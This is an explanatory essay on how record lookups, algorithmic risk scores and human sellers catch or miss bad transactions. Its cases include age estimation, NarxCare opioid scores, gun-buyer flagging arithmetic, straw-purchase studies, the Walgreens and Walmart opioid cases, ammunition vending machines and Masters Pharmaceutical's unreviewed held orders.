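A lookup is wrong when the record doesn't match the facts or belongs to someone else. If a digital proof gives a birth year of 2007 and the customer was born in 2009, the error is clear. An error in a credit score shows only across many borrowers. A score of 0.08 means that about 8 in 100 such borrowers should default, so it is wrong if 20 in 100 do, but a single default doesn't make it wrong. Using a threshold also means accepting some wrong decisions in advance. For example, if a shop used Yoti's algorithm with a threshold of 25, about one in fifteen 17-year-olds would pass.

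It is therefore much harder to prove that a score was wrong about a particular person than that a lookup was. A NICS applicant mistaken for a felon can send in fingerprints. Among scores, age estimates are unusually easy to check, because a 19-year-old whom the camera takes for 16 can produce a passport. But a borrower refused at 0.12 can't show that she would have repaid, because she never got the loan. The lender can't identify its false refusals either, because it sees which approved borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. With NICS, the false releases are hard to trace.

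Adding a missing acquittal to a criminal record changes the result for that person alone. A score can be corrected in the same way if it rests on a wrong input, such as a debt that belongs to another person. But if all the inputs are right and the decision is still wrong, the lender has to refit the model or move the threshold, and either will change the outcome for many other people. Similarly, a shop that lowers its estimated-age threshold from 28 to 25 so that fewer 20-year-olds have to show ID also lets more 17-year-olds through.

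A customer who fails a lookup can get a complete reason, such as "the birth date on your passport is in March 2010", and can dispute it if it is untrue. A 30-year-old who is told "the camera estimated that you are 22" has nothing to dispute, because the camera did make that estimate. Lenders can do somewhat better by naming the inputs that lowered a score the most, but this is only part of the explanation, since the same high debts might have been acceptable with a larger income or a shorter loan.

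Scores also depend on who the customers are. If 1,000 children try to buy wine at a shop using Yoti's algorithm, and 900 are aged 14 and 100 are 17, the camera passes about 16 of them. If the numbers are reversed, the same camera at the same threshold passes about 61, nearly four times as many false releases. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a test with too many 14-year-olds will likewise make an algorithm look better than it will be in use. A credit model fitted in years of rising wages has a similar weakness if the lender is still using it when unemployment climbs.

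Subtracting a birth date from today's date works equally well for everyone. Other lookups can vary in accuracy between populations. A search of court records, for example, will produce more errors in a state that keeps them badly, but someone can find out which records are missing and supply them.

### When accurate records add up to a judgement

American pharmacists use both lookups and algorithmic judgements for the same patient. US states run prescription monitoring programmes, databases to which pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense. A pharmacist can look up whether a patient collected oxycodone from another pharmacy last week, and the entry is either right or wrong. Many states also use NarxCare, a Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health) product that turns those entries into risk scores.

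NarxCare gives each patient separate scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, along with a score for overdose risk. The inputs include how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used over the past two years, the doses, and whether prescriptions overlapped. The company behind NarxCare says about three quarters of patients score below 200 on the drug scores and about 1 percent score above 650. These scores are therefore closer to a ranking than to a probability, and a score of 650 does not mean a 65 percent chance of any outcome.

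The doctor or pharmacist gets the scores at the top of a report, above a chart of the patient's prescriptions. The patient usually sees neither and may learn only that the pharmacy won't fill the prescription.

An algorithm's judgement can be misleading even when every entry it draws on is accurate. A cancer patient may get opioids from a surgeon, an oncologist and an emergency doctor, and may use a second pharmacy because the first has run out. Those inputs make her look a lot like someone collecting drugs from several doctors to misuse them. She can't fix this by having her record corrected, because it contains no errors.

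Maia Szalavitz's 2021 Wired article, *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, describes a woman with endometriosis who lost her doctor's care over her NarxCare score. She eventually learned that the database included drugs prescribed for her dogs under her name. She couldn't have identified the cause from the score alone, but the underlying entries were still there to look up.

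Validation studies give the score some support, at least for patients like those studied. In 2021, Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared the opioid scores of pharmacy patients in Ohio and Indiana with the patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The two agreed well enough for the researchers to propose cut-off scores for pharmacists. But the study did not compare the scores with later overdoses or test whether patients do better when pharmacists act on them. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), the law professor Jennifer Oliva objected that the formula is proprietary and lacks adequate independent validation, and that inputs such as the number of prescribers count against people with complicated illnesses.

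The company replies that NarxCare should support clinical decisions, not replace them. Its reports carry a notice that nothing in them should be the sole justification for providing or refusing medication. This is a reasonable answer when the pharmacist can find out more. A call to the prescriber would settle the cancer patient's case in a few minutes, but if nobody calls, the score determines the outcome despite the notice.

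### Looking for 50 people among 100,000

A seller may have nobody to call to check whether a buyer intends to harm someone, and buyers who do are extremely rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply to buy guns and 50 of them intend to harm someone. Suppose also that a score flags 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. That accuracy is probably much better than anyone could achieve using the facts on a gun buyer's form.

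The score flags 45 of the 50 buyers who intend harm. It also flags 5 percent of the other 99,950 buyers, which is about 4,998 people. So only 0.9 percent of the roughly 5,040 people it flags intend harm.

A flag is real evidence that a buyer intends harm, but so few buyers do that a flagged buyer is still almost certainly harmless. Before anyone runs the score, the odds that a given buyer intends harm are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. The score flags 90 percent of dangerous buyers and 5 percent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18 (90 divided by 5), which raises them to about 1 to 111.

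At least half of the flags would be right only if the score wrongly flagged no more than 45 of the 99,950 harmless buyers, or 0.045 percent, which is about 1/111 of the number in the example. The seller could reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, but would then catch fewer of the 50 harmful buyers.

The lender with the sanctions list could eliminate nearly all its false alerts by comparing birth dates. Mistakes about a person's intent can't be fixed this way because no database records intent.

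Refusing every flagged buyer automatically would therefore turn away about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one, and five dangerous buyers would still get their guns. Some people would accept this because a killing is so much worse than a lost sale, but the harmless buyers would have no fact to correct and no way to prove that they mean no harm. The wine shop can tolerate a high rate of wrong flags only because a flagged adult can show a passport and buy her wine within a minute.

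Sending the cases to a person can still leave many errors. Suppose a reviewer interviews all 5,040 buyers, correctly refuses 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer would refuse 36 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 15 would be right. The reviewer would also approve nine dangerous buyers, in addition to the five whom the score missed. Even this assumes that the reviewer stays careful through thousands of interviews with harmless people.

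The reviewer's figures also depend on evidence that the score didn't use. Someone who rereads the same form will mostly repeat the score's mistakes. A reviewer who can talk to the buyer, call the local police or search for a recent protection order might learn something new. A flag is a better reason to delay the sale briefly for these checks than to refuse it. If the checks turn up a disqualifying record, the seller can refuse because of the record, and the buyer can challenge it.

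## What the person at the counter adds

In May 2009, two young men went into Badger Guns, a shop near Milwaukee, Wisconsin. One was 18, three years too young to buy a handgun from a dealer. He pointed to the pistol he wanted, and his companion filled in the form and bought it. The companion could legally own a gun and passed the background check. About a month later, the 18-year-old used the pistol to shoot two police officers. Both survived, and in 2015 a jury ordered the shop to pay them nearly $6 million.

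The clerk could see evidence of a straw purchase in the shop by watching who chose the gun. A better database would not have helped, because the companion's record was accurate.

### What a seller can notice

Sometimes the evidence comes from someone other than the buyer. In June 2012, Janet Delana phoned a gun shop in Odessa, Missouri, and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a serious mental illness. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol after she passed the background check, and she killed her father with it the same day. The shop later settled with Delana for $2.2 million.

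A seller can also become suspicious without meeting the buyer. In *Trust Your Gut*, a report by the Atlanta radio station WABE, a private seller named Pander describes an email he received late one evening from a man who wanted a gun for his girlfriend and proposed meeting at 11 that night. Pander had sold about five guns through online adverts without any problems, but the hurry and the mention of a girlfriend worried him.

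Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. If one man picks out a gun and another man signs for it, the main innocent explanation is a gift, and a clerk can ask about that. A customer who seems upset could be grieving or ill, and someone planning suicide may seem calm. In one week in 2009, three unconnected people bought guns from the same New Hampshire shop and killed themselves within hours. All three had dealt with a salesperson. Dealers and suicide-prevention workers in the state then wrote guidance on warning signs, which seems sensible, though there is little evidence on how often a salesperson can spot them.

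A gun dealer may refuse a sale over any of these signs, but not for a reason that civil rights law forbids, such as race. The dealer must refuse if the signs give reasonable cause to believe that the law disqualifies the buyer. However, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun and ammunition sellers from most lawsuits over customers' crimes. It makes exceptions for sellers who knowingly break the law and for those who supply a person they should know is likely to misuse the weapon. The cases in Wisconsin and Missouri could go ahead because the plaintiffs could point to what the staff had seen or heard.

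### Telling a gun dealer about the boyfriend

Two teams of researchers have telephoned gun dealers and described something close to a straw purchase. For *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003), Sorenson and Vittes chose 120 handgun dealers, six in each of 20 large American cities, and randomly assigned each dealer a male or female caller and one of three stories. The caller wanted a handgun for themselves, as a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, or for a girlfriend or boyfriend who "needs it". A gift is legal, but the sale in the last story would be illegal.

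In 2005, researchers in California tried a similar script on 149 handgun retailers. Two women made the calls, each saying her boyfriend knew which gun he wanted and had asked her to buy it. If the dealer asked, she said that the gun was not a gift and that her boyfriend was paying.

| What the caller told the dealer | Where | Dealers willing to sell |
|---|---|---|
| The gun is for me | 20 large cities | 87.5% |
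| It is a gift for my girlfriend or boyfriend | 20 large cities | about 70% |
| My girlfriend or boyfriend needs me to buy it | 20 large cities | 52.5% |
| The same, "because s/he isn't allowed to" | a further 20 dealers | 20% |
| My boyfriend asked me to buy it for him | California | 20.1% |

About 87.5 percent of dealers would sell to an ordinary caller and 52.5 percent to one with a suspicious story, which suggests that the story put off about four in ten of those who would otherwise have sold. But four of the 20 dealers who heard that the real recipient was not allowed a gun still agreed to sell.

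The Californian dealers did better, perhaps because the state licenses and inspects gun shops itself. Even there, nine dealers who refused also told the caller how to complete the purchase, or hinted that they would ignore the call if she came to the shop. Of the 30 who agreed, 14 warned her that she would be responsible for whatever her boyfriend did with the gun, so they evidently understood the risk and considered it her responsibility.

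One of the two women who made the calls got far fewer agreements than the other. She was a few years younger and had a noticeably higher voice, so dealers may have taken her for a teenager. Many dealers also misheard the request as being about a gift, so some of the 30 agreements may have been innocent. If willingness on the phone predicts bad sales, the dealers who agreed should have sold more guns that police later traced than other dealers did, but they had not. The researchers suspected that their script was too ambiguous and that the worst dealers might already have gone out of business.

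Phone answers can also be a poor guide to what happens at the counter. *Not sold here*, a study of pharmacies in Tijuana, Mexico, compared the two for syringes, which pharmacies there could legally sell. Of 120 pharmacies that told a caller they sold syringes, only 32.5 percent sold one to a mystery shopper. Three pharmacies that had told the caller they didn't sell syringes sold one at the counter. A gun dealer might also be stricter or laxer in person, and we can't tell which from the phone studies.

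A bigger limitation is that the callers confessed. Real straw buyers presumably don't mention the boyfriend, so the studies measure how dealers respond when they are told about a straw purchase, not how often they would suspect one unprompted. Giffords cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of dealers reported at least one attempted straw purchase in the previous year. That suggests dealers do recognise some attempts, but they can report only the ones they noticed, and nobody knows how often they sold to a straw buyer without noticing.

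### Teenagers at tills and on websites

Age checks are easier to test, because researchers or inspectors can send in a buyer of known age. Under a 1992 federal law, American states must regularly have minors try to buy tobacco from shops. The federal agency that collects the results reported that about 40 percent of shops sold to the minors in 1997 and 9.6 percent in 2013. The minors in these tests usually don't lie about their age or show false ID, so a determined teenager would probably succeed more often. Even so, shops employed human cashiers in both years, and the share that sold to minors fell by three-quarters as states kept inspecting them.

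Without that pressure, a cashier may barely check at all. For *Shop floor compliance with age restrictions for tobacco sales*, van Hoof, Gosselt and de Jong (2010) had 15-year-olds try to buy cigarettes 100 times in Dutch shops. Some shops left the age check to the cashier, and in others a person elsewhere checked the customer by camera. Shops that relied on the cashier followed the law in 12 percent of attempts, and shops with the remote check did so in 96 percent. The remote checker had a worse view of the customer than the cashier did, but had only one job, no queue, and no reason to care whether the shop made the sale.

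Websites often failed to stop underage buyers in tests from that period. *Electronic Cigarette Sales to Minors via the Internet* (Williams, Derrick and Ribisl, 2015) reports a 2014 test in which 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 tried to order e-cigarettes from 98 American websites. Eighteen orders failed for reasons unrelated to age. Of the remaining 80, sellers rejected five because of an age check and 75 arrived. No delivery company tried to check the recipient's age. In an earlier test of online alcohol sales by Williams and Ribisl (2012), buyers aged 18 to 20 placed 100 orders, of which 45 arrived and 28 failed because of an age check.

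Dutch cashiers sold to 15-year-olds in 88 percent of attempts, nearly as often as the e-cigarette websites did (94 percent), so having a person at the till doesn't by itself explain the 9.6 percent for shops. Many of the websites asked for no proof of age, so their sales to minors mostly weren't errors by automated age checks. The old figures may also overstate how easy these purchases are today, because in December 2020 Congress extended to e-cigarettes the rules for mail-order cigarettes, which include an ID check on delivery.

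Refusing a sale is riskier for a cashier than for a machine, because an angry customer can shout at the cashier or hit them. Scotland made it a specific offence in 2021 to assault, threaten or abuse a retail worker, and treats the offence as more serious if the worker was enforcing an age limit. A cashier who earns an hourly wage and has a queue of ten people also has little to gain from arguing about a customer's age.

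### The pharmacist's corresponding responsibility

American pharmacists have a stronger duty to refuse than cashiers or gun dealers. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, 21 CFR 1306.04(a), requires doctors to prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids only for a legitimate medical purpose, in the usual course of professional practice. The doctor is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an illegitimate prescription faces the same penalties as the person who wrote it.

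A doctor's valid signature is not enough for a pharmacist to fill a prescription, because many illegitimate prescriptions come from licensed doctors who write them for money. The pharmacist has to judge independently whether a prescription has a medical purpose, and resolve any "red flags", or warning signs, before handing over the drugs. A federal judge explained this duty in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Regarding Walgreens* (2022), after San Francisco sued Walgreens, the city's largest pharmacy chain, over its part in the opioid epidemic.

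*Prescribing Red Flags* (Houck, 2025), an article on a law firm's blog, lists the red flags that the US government set out in a later case against Walgreens. They include early refills, very high opioid doses and several doctors prescribing the same type of drug to one patient. Other red flags are patients travelling a long way to the doctor, or paying cash for opioids while using insurance for everything else. Another is the "trinity" of an opioid, a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) and a muscle relaxant, a combination popular with people who misuse drugs.

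Software could detect nearly everything on this list from pharmacy records. The pharmacist is more useful for finding out whether a red flag has an innocent explanation. A patient who travels 80 miles to a clinic and pays cash, for example, may be seeing the nearest specialist and may have lost her insurance along with her job. The pharmacist can check the diagnosis and phone the clinic.

Phoning the doctor doesn't always settle whether a prescription is legitimate, because a doctor who sells prescriptions will confirm that he wrote it. The pharmacist then has to decide whether to trust him, and might doubt him if a dozen of his other patients have come in with the same drug at the same dose. This decision is open judgement, even though it starts from records.

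Walgreens has disputed how far the duty extends. In January 2025 it sued the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces the controlled-drug laws. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued that earlier rules had placed "only limited obligations" on pharmacists to refuse, and that the DEA had made them stricter without following the proper procedure. The argument has some basis in the regulation. It has used the phrase "corresponding responsibility" since 1971, but it penalizes only *knowingly* filling a bad prescription and doesn't specify how many phone calls a pharmacist must make first. Walgreens agreed to drop the suit as part of a wider settlement, so the court never ruled on the question.

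### When the shop wants the sale

That settlement ended a much larger government case. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in January 2025 in *Justice Department Files Nationwide Lawsuit Alleging Walgreens Knowingly Filled Millions of Prescriptions*, alleging that the company had filled unlawful prescriptions since about August 2012 despite clear red flags. The department also alleged that Walgreens pressed its pharmacists to work too fast to check prescriptions and kept information from them, including by stopping them from warning one another about particular doctors.

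In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million, plus $50 million if the company changed hands before its 2032 financial year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*. The government based the sum on what Walgreens could afford. The settlement involved no finding of liability, and the company told investors it wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of more litigation, as Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens will pay up to $350M in settlement with DOJ* reports.

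The San Francisco ruling is stronger evidence, because the judge reached it after a trial. He found that from 2006 to 2020 the city's Walgreens pharmacies had filled hundreds of thousands of opioid prescriptions that had red flags, without checking them adequately. The company had not given pharmacists enough time, staff or resources, and they were under constant pressure to fill prescriptions quickly. Walgreens later agreed to pay the city $230 million.

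One trial exhibit, the email *incident at store 7832* (2018), describes an example of this pressure. A pharmacist named Jaeger told the company that he had refused to fill an opioid prescription at a Walgreens in Long Beach, California, and that the customer had complained. Two managers from other stores then told him and a colleague that a prescription failed the company's policy only if it was too early or the dose was unsafe. Walgreens had a checklist for these drugs, and the managers insisted that a pharmacist who had ticked "yes" to every question had to fill the prescription.

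The checklist was supposed to make pharmacists look for problems, but the managers interpreted it as removing pharmacists' right to refuse for any reason not on the list. Jaeger thought the real problem was who managed the pharmacists. Store managers wrote their evaluations, helped decide on promotions and, he claimed, received bonuses that depended partly on customer satisfaction. He said he had earlier refused a young customer 100 tablets each of an opioid and a sedative. The customer had taken neither drug before, and the doctor's office was 30 miles away. After the customer complained, Jaeger's manager threatened to write him up for insubordination.

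This is one employee's account. Walgreens investigated and concluded that the managers had been trying to resolve a customer complaint but had gone about it improperly. Some of Jaeger's reasoning is also questionable. He counted the customer's threat to complain to head office as a red flag, citing a DEA leaflet that lists an assertive personality among the signs of drug abuse. A patient in severe pain might well be assertive when a pharmacist refuses to fill her prescription.

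Pharmacists at Walmart apparently did refuse to fill opioid prescriptions. According to the DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), they sent the company's compliance team thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms, many of which identified doctors who were running "pill mills". The government alleged that the team did not analyse the forms and let the company keep filling those doctors' prescriptions. One director wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a far better use of managers' time. Walmart settled in August 2026, again without a finding of liability.

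If the allegations are right, the pharmacists were doing their job well. But a customer refused by one pharmacist could try another Walmart, where the pharmacist might not know about the refusal. Software could have shared the valuable information in the forms with every branch overnight. Instead, each pharmacist had to find out about the same doctor separately.

Both settlements are meant to correct these conditions. Walgreens must verify for seven years that its pharmacies have enough staff to meet their legal duties, and must block prescriptions from doctors it knows are writing illegitimate ones. Walmart must set up a hotline, monitor what its pharmacies dispense and evaluate suspicious prescribers.

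### Refusing the wrong customer

A seller who can refuse on a hunch can also refuse out of prejudice. The law forbids rejecting a borrower because of race, but a loan officer can just ignore an email. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues emailed American loan officers under names that suggested a white or a black sender. Having a black-sounding name reduced replies about as much as having a credit score 71 points lower.

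Automation can reduce this kind of discrimination. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The lenders bore no credit risk, so they had little financial reason to prefer some eligible firms to others. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they also lent more to black-owned firms, partly because small loans became cheaper to handle and partly because automation removed human bias.

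The program suited automation because eligibility depended mostly on documents. Straw purchases and pill mills are harder to recognise from documents alone, so gun dealers and pharmacists need more discretion, which brings a risk of bias. A dealer who relies on instinct may be quicker to suspect a young black man who comes in with a friend than an older white man who does the same. If the dealer refuses the sale, he leaves no record that anyone could compare with his other decisions.

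In the Tijuana study, most pharmacies failed to sell a legal syringe, and the most common reason they gave was that they didn't stock syringes. The researchers knew that many of these pharmacies had said on the phone that they did. An ordinary customer would have had no way to know this and might have just left.

Jaeger told the customer only that the prescription didn't meet company guidelines and that no Walgreens could fill it. One of the managers who argued with him reasonably demanded that he give the actual reason. A customer who knows the reason can point out a mistake or ask the doctor to explain the dose. An unexplained refusal, like an unexplained risk score, gives a legitimate patient nothing to respond to.

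### Ammunition from a supermarket machine

American Rounds, a Dallas company, sells ammunition from machines, without a human seller. In November 2023 it installed one in a supermarket in Pell City, Alabama. By July 2024 it had machines in eight supermarkets in Alabama, Oklahoma and Texas and was about to open another in Colorado, according to NPR's *Bread and bullets* (2024). At least one Alabama supermarket no longer had its machine by then.

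The customer chooses a box of cartridges on the machine's touch screen and scans an identity card. The machine checks that the card is genuine and in date and that the customer is at least 21, a higher minimum age than federal law sets for rifle and shotgun ammunition. A camera then compares the customer's face with the photo on the card, and the machine cancels the sale if they don't match.

The machine doesn't check whether the customer has a felony conviction or a domestic violence order, although federal law bars people with either from having guns or ammunition. Sellers don't have to check either, except in the few states that require a background check or a licence for ammunition. The chief executive, Grant Magers, told NPR that the company had no plans to add a background check.

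In August 2024, Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren asked ATF to do everything it could to keep the machines out of supermarkets. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2024), they objected that the machines can't tell whether customers are eligible and that face recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. They also argued that an experienced gun shop employee might notice a customer in distress or stop a straw purchase, and that nobody can do this when a machine makes the sale. The criminologist George Tita had already made the same point to NPR, saying that nobody at a machine asks customers whether they are all right or why they need the ammunition.

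Magers had already answered this kind of criticism in July. He said that many shops keep ammunition on open shelves "like boxes of cereal", where people can steal it, and that minors can order it from websites. His machines are locked steel boxes under camera surveillance, and he called them the safest way of selling ammunition on the market.

The senators compare the machines with an attentive gun shop employee, while Magers compares them with a supermarket or a website. In most states none of these sellers has to check criminal records. A supermarket cashier with a queue probably won't ask what the ammunition is for, and may not look closely at the ID. A machine that scans the ID every time could well be better at stopping a 17-year-old, though American Rounds would need to publish the results of test purchases to show it. But replacing an attentive gun shop employee with a machine gives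 up a real chance of noticing that something is wrong.

Some of the senators' concerns also have little to do with the missing employee. The senators mention that the machines don't limit how much a customer can buy, and that several mass shooters had built up large stocks of ammunition. Software can count cartridges at least as well as a cashier can, so American Rounds could set a limit, or a state could require one.

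American Rounds planned to expand its ammunition vending machines to more stores in 2025, according to The Post Millennial's *Ammo vending machines come to US grocery stores*. In February 2026, the ammunition retailer Target Sports USA showed its own machine at a trade fair in Pennsylvania, according to Vending Times' *Target Sports intros ammo vending machines* (2026). The machine verifies ID and, the company claims, has safeguards to comply with the law. In *Target Sports USA Is Putting Ammo in Vending Machines*, a post on a firearms blog, Josh C points out that the company's announcement doesn't explain what those safeguards are.

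### Ammunition from a website

In May 2018, according to prosecutors, a 17-year-old killed eight students and two teachers at his school in Santa Fe, Texas, with his father's guns. Earlier that year he had ordered more than 100 rounds of ammunition from Luckygunner, an online retailer based in Tennessee. According to a lawsuit by victims' families, he had to tick a box accepting terms that included being old enough, but he didn't have to enter a birth date or show ID. The families said he paid with a prepaid card and the automated system approved the order in under two minutes.

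Federal law forbids selling handgun ammunition to someone the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is under 18. This gives websites an incentive not to ask customers their age, because a company that never asks has less reason to believe that a buyer is under 18. The families argued that Luckygunner had designed its website to avoid finding out. The company argued that the 2005 law protecting gun and ammunition sellers barred the claim, but the Texas courts let the case continue. Luckygunner settled in 2023 and agreed to keep an age verification system in place for its ammunition sales.

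The families also sued the teenager's parents. In 2024 a jury cleared the parents but assigned 20 percent of the responsibility for the shooting to Luckygunner and 80 percent to the teenager. The company owed nothing more because it had already settled. The jury evidently thought the company could bear some blame even though none of its staff had looked at the order.

Checking the customer's birth date against a public record, or scanning an identity card, would probably have stopped this sale without a person's involvement. The same company's part in an earlier shooting is a harder case.

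In July 2012 a 24-year-old killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. He had bought over 4,000 rounds from Luckygunner and more from other online sellers. He was an adult with no disqualifying record, so an age or background check would not have stopped him. The parents of one victim sued Luckygunner. In 2015 a federal judge dismissed the case under the law that protects sellers and ordered the parents to pay the company's legal costs of about $200,000.

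The same man also bought four guns in person from shops near Denver. He passed the background checks, and none of the staff stopped him. When he applied by email to join a shooting range, the owner phoned back and heard a voicemail greeting so bizarre that he told his staff not to let the man join without speaking to him first. The owner's suspicion turned out to be right, but he had heard only one recording, whereas several gun shop employees had met the man and still sold him guns. Many harmless people have strange voicemail greetings, so a dealer who refused customers for that reason would nearly always be wrong.

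### When a seller is a safeguard

A supermarket cashier who scans a box of cartridges with the groceries has very little time to notice anything, and usually has a manager who wants the queue to move. The cashier does little more than operate the till. Replacing them with a machine that checks every ID might mean missing a few things a cashier would have noticed by chance, but it would probably stop more underage buyers.

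A gun dealer is better placed to be a safeguard. Choosing a gun and filling in the form take long enough for the dealer to ask questions, and an owner who works behind the counter can refuse a sale without anyone's permission. The phone studies show that many dealers don't use this power well. But NICS can't catch most of the cases that a dealer might, such as one man choosing a gun for another to buy. So even an imperfect dealer can add some protection, provided that the dealer has more to lose from a bad sale than from a refusal.

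Whether a salaried employee can refuse in practice depends mostly on the employer. If a manager reverses refusals, marks employees down for complaints or ignores their reports, employees will learn to approve everything, even if the law gives them full authority to refuse. The employer also controls how much time they have for each decision. Checking a suspicious prescription might take ten minutes, and a pharmacist who has two minutes for each customer can't do that without falling behind.

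Pharmacists can do much of their checking, such as reading a patient's history and phoning the prescriber, just as easily from an office, away from the queue and the store manager. The Dutch cigarette tests suggest that this distance can help, although the remote staff there only had to check an age. For many flagged prescriptions, a pharmacist with enough time in an office would probably be a better safeguard than a hurried one who can see the patient.

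## When staff clear flagged cases without examining them

Companies that handle thousands of transactions a day often check them in an office away from the counter. Software compares each order, payment or claim with a rule and holds the unusual ones for an employee, who decides which to release. Formally, this keeps the employee in the loop, because a held case can't move without them. The rule doesn't show why a case is unusual, so the employee is supposed to find out by phoning the customer or reading a file. That may take half an hour, whereas releasing the case takes one click.

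### The held orders at Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that supplied pharmacies across the United States, had a system of this kind for opioids. Wholesalers of controlled drugs must register with the DEA, run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and report those orders to the agency. Judge Pillard describes what happened at the company in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

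In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of filling suspicious hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled in April 2009, paying $500,000 and promising a system that would detect such orders.

For each controlled drug, the new computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six calendar months. If an order took the pharmacy's total over any 30 days above that limit, the program held the order. For example, if a pharmacy's highest month was 9,000 oxycodone tablets and it had ordered 8,500 in the past 30 days, the program would hold a new order for 1,000. The program also held orders that came more often than in any of the six months, or that didn't fit the pharmacy's usual timing.

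An employee then had to investigate, following a written protocol. They had to phone the pharmacy for an explanation, record the answer and verify it independently. They also had to get a report of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month, to see whether it sold an ordinary mix of medicines or mostly opioids. Finally, they had to read the pharmacy's file, including notes from any visits, when Masters' staff looked for warning signs such as queues at odd hours and out-of-state number plates in the car park. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, the employee could ship the order. Otherwise Masters had to refuse it and tell the DEA.

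The rule was crude, so it needed a procedure like this. Suppose an honest pharmacy's monthly orders rise and fall at random, with no trend. The latest month will be the highest of seven about one time in seven, so the pharmacy will exceed its limit once or twice a year for each drug. A phone call should be enough to explain most of these holds. The rule could also miss a pharmacy that had always ordered far too much, because its limit would be just as high.

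The DEA found that staff skipped the procedure hundreds of times, and the court upheld its findings. Staff deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered the hold, then shipped what was left. This may have kept some oxycodone from the pharmacies, but it also kept the DEA from learning that the pharmacies had asked for more. The DEA combines reports from many suppliers to find illegal sellers. A pharmacy that spreads its orders over four wholesalers might look only slightly unusual to each.

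Employees released other orders unchanged, often with no record that anyone had phoned the pharmacy. When they did phone, they tended to accept whatever the pharmacy told them. City View, a pharmacy in Florida, said it ordered so much oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre. Nobody at Masters recorded the names of the homes or how many residents they had. Another pharmacy mentioned the 60 doctors in its building, and nobody asked whether any of them had reason to prescribe such strong opioids.

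In some notes, employees justified orders as being within the pharmacy's limit, even though the program had held them for exceeding it. They also wrote that they were filling orders "with reservation", but didn't tell the DEA about their doubts. Because the program calculated each limit from past orders, releasing one large order could raise the limit for the next six months.

### Why a held order was suspicious until someone cleared it

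In 2013 the DEA began proceedings to revoke Masters' registration, this time over oxycodone. Gail Randall, the DEA administrative law judge who heard the case, recommended against revocation in 2014. In her view, Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs to the illegal market. She found one failure to report, but didn't think it justified revocation.

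Her reading has some appeal because, if most holds are harmless, reporting all of them would send the DEA many useless reports, and the staff are there to sort them. But it also rewards a company for not investigating holds, because its staff will then never conclude that a pharmacy is diverting drugs.

The DEA's acting administrator rejected her recommendation in September 2015 and revoked the registration. He reasoned that it takes far less evidence to suspect something than to find it likely. Under the DEA's regulation, orders are suspicious if they are unusually large or frequent, or deviate substantially from a normal pattern. The program held orders for these same reasons, so Masters had to report every held order unless its staff had dispelled the suspicion.

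The D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in June 2017. Pillard pointed out that Masters' manual described the program as holding orders that met the regulation's criteria. She also thought it common sense that an order is unusual if it departs from a six-month trend. Masters objected that the program held many harmless orders too, so nobody could know whether an order was suspicious until an employee had investigated it. Pillard replied that this would make the company's case even weaker. If only the investigations could identify suspicious orders, Masters would have had no working system, because its staff routinely failed to carry them out.

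Under the court's ruling, a wholesaler has to investigate a held order only if it hopes to clear and ship it. Otherwise, it can report the order and decline to ship it.

The court deferred heavily to the DEA on the facts and on the meaning of the agency's own regulation. In 2019 the Supreme Court narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, so a court today might examine more closely what counts as "suspicious". But Pillard's point about the missing investigations doesn't depend on deference.

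Masters' chief compliance officer testified that staff had investigated every held order, but the company's files suggested otherwise. Masters had told the DEA that it permanently kept documentation on all held orders, so the acting administrator took a missing note of a phone call as evidence that nobody had made the call.

Masters also argued that DEA inspectors had reviewed the system in August 2009 and never sent a written objection. But the system was only a few days old, so the inspectors could assess only the written procedure. They told Masters that it could be effective "if properly implemented". The staff then failed to implement it, and Masters lost the right to sell controlled drugs.

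### More flags than the staff can examine

The court didn't need to decide why Masters' staff behaved as they did. They may have been careless or keen to keep their customers. In many companies, lack of time alone would lead staff to do the same.

Suppose a wholesaler's software holds 120 orders a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, so the reviews need 40 hours of work a day. The wholesaler's four reviewers each have six hours a day left after breaks, meetings and email, which makes 24 hours. The company is 16 hours short every day.

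| What the company does | What happens to the 120 flags |
|---|---|
| Hires three more reviewers | Each gets 20 minutes |
| Shortens the review | Each gets 12 minutes |
| Raises the threshold | 72 get 20 minutes, and the software no longer flags the other 48 |
| Lets the queue grow | 72 get 20 minutes, and 48 wait, making about 1,000 after a month |

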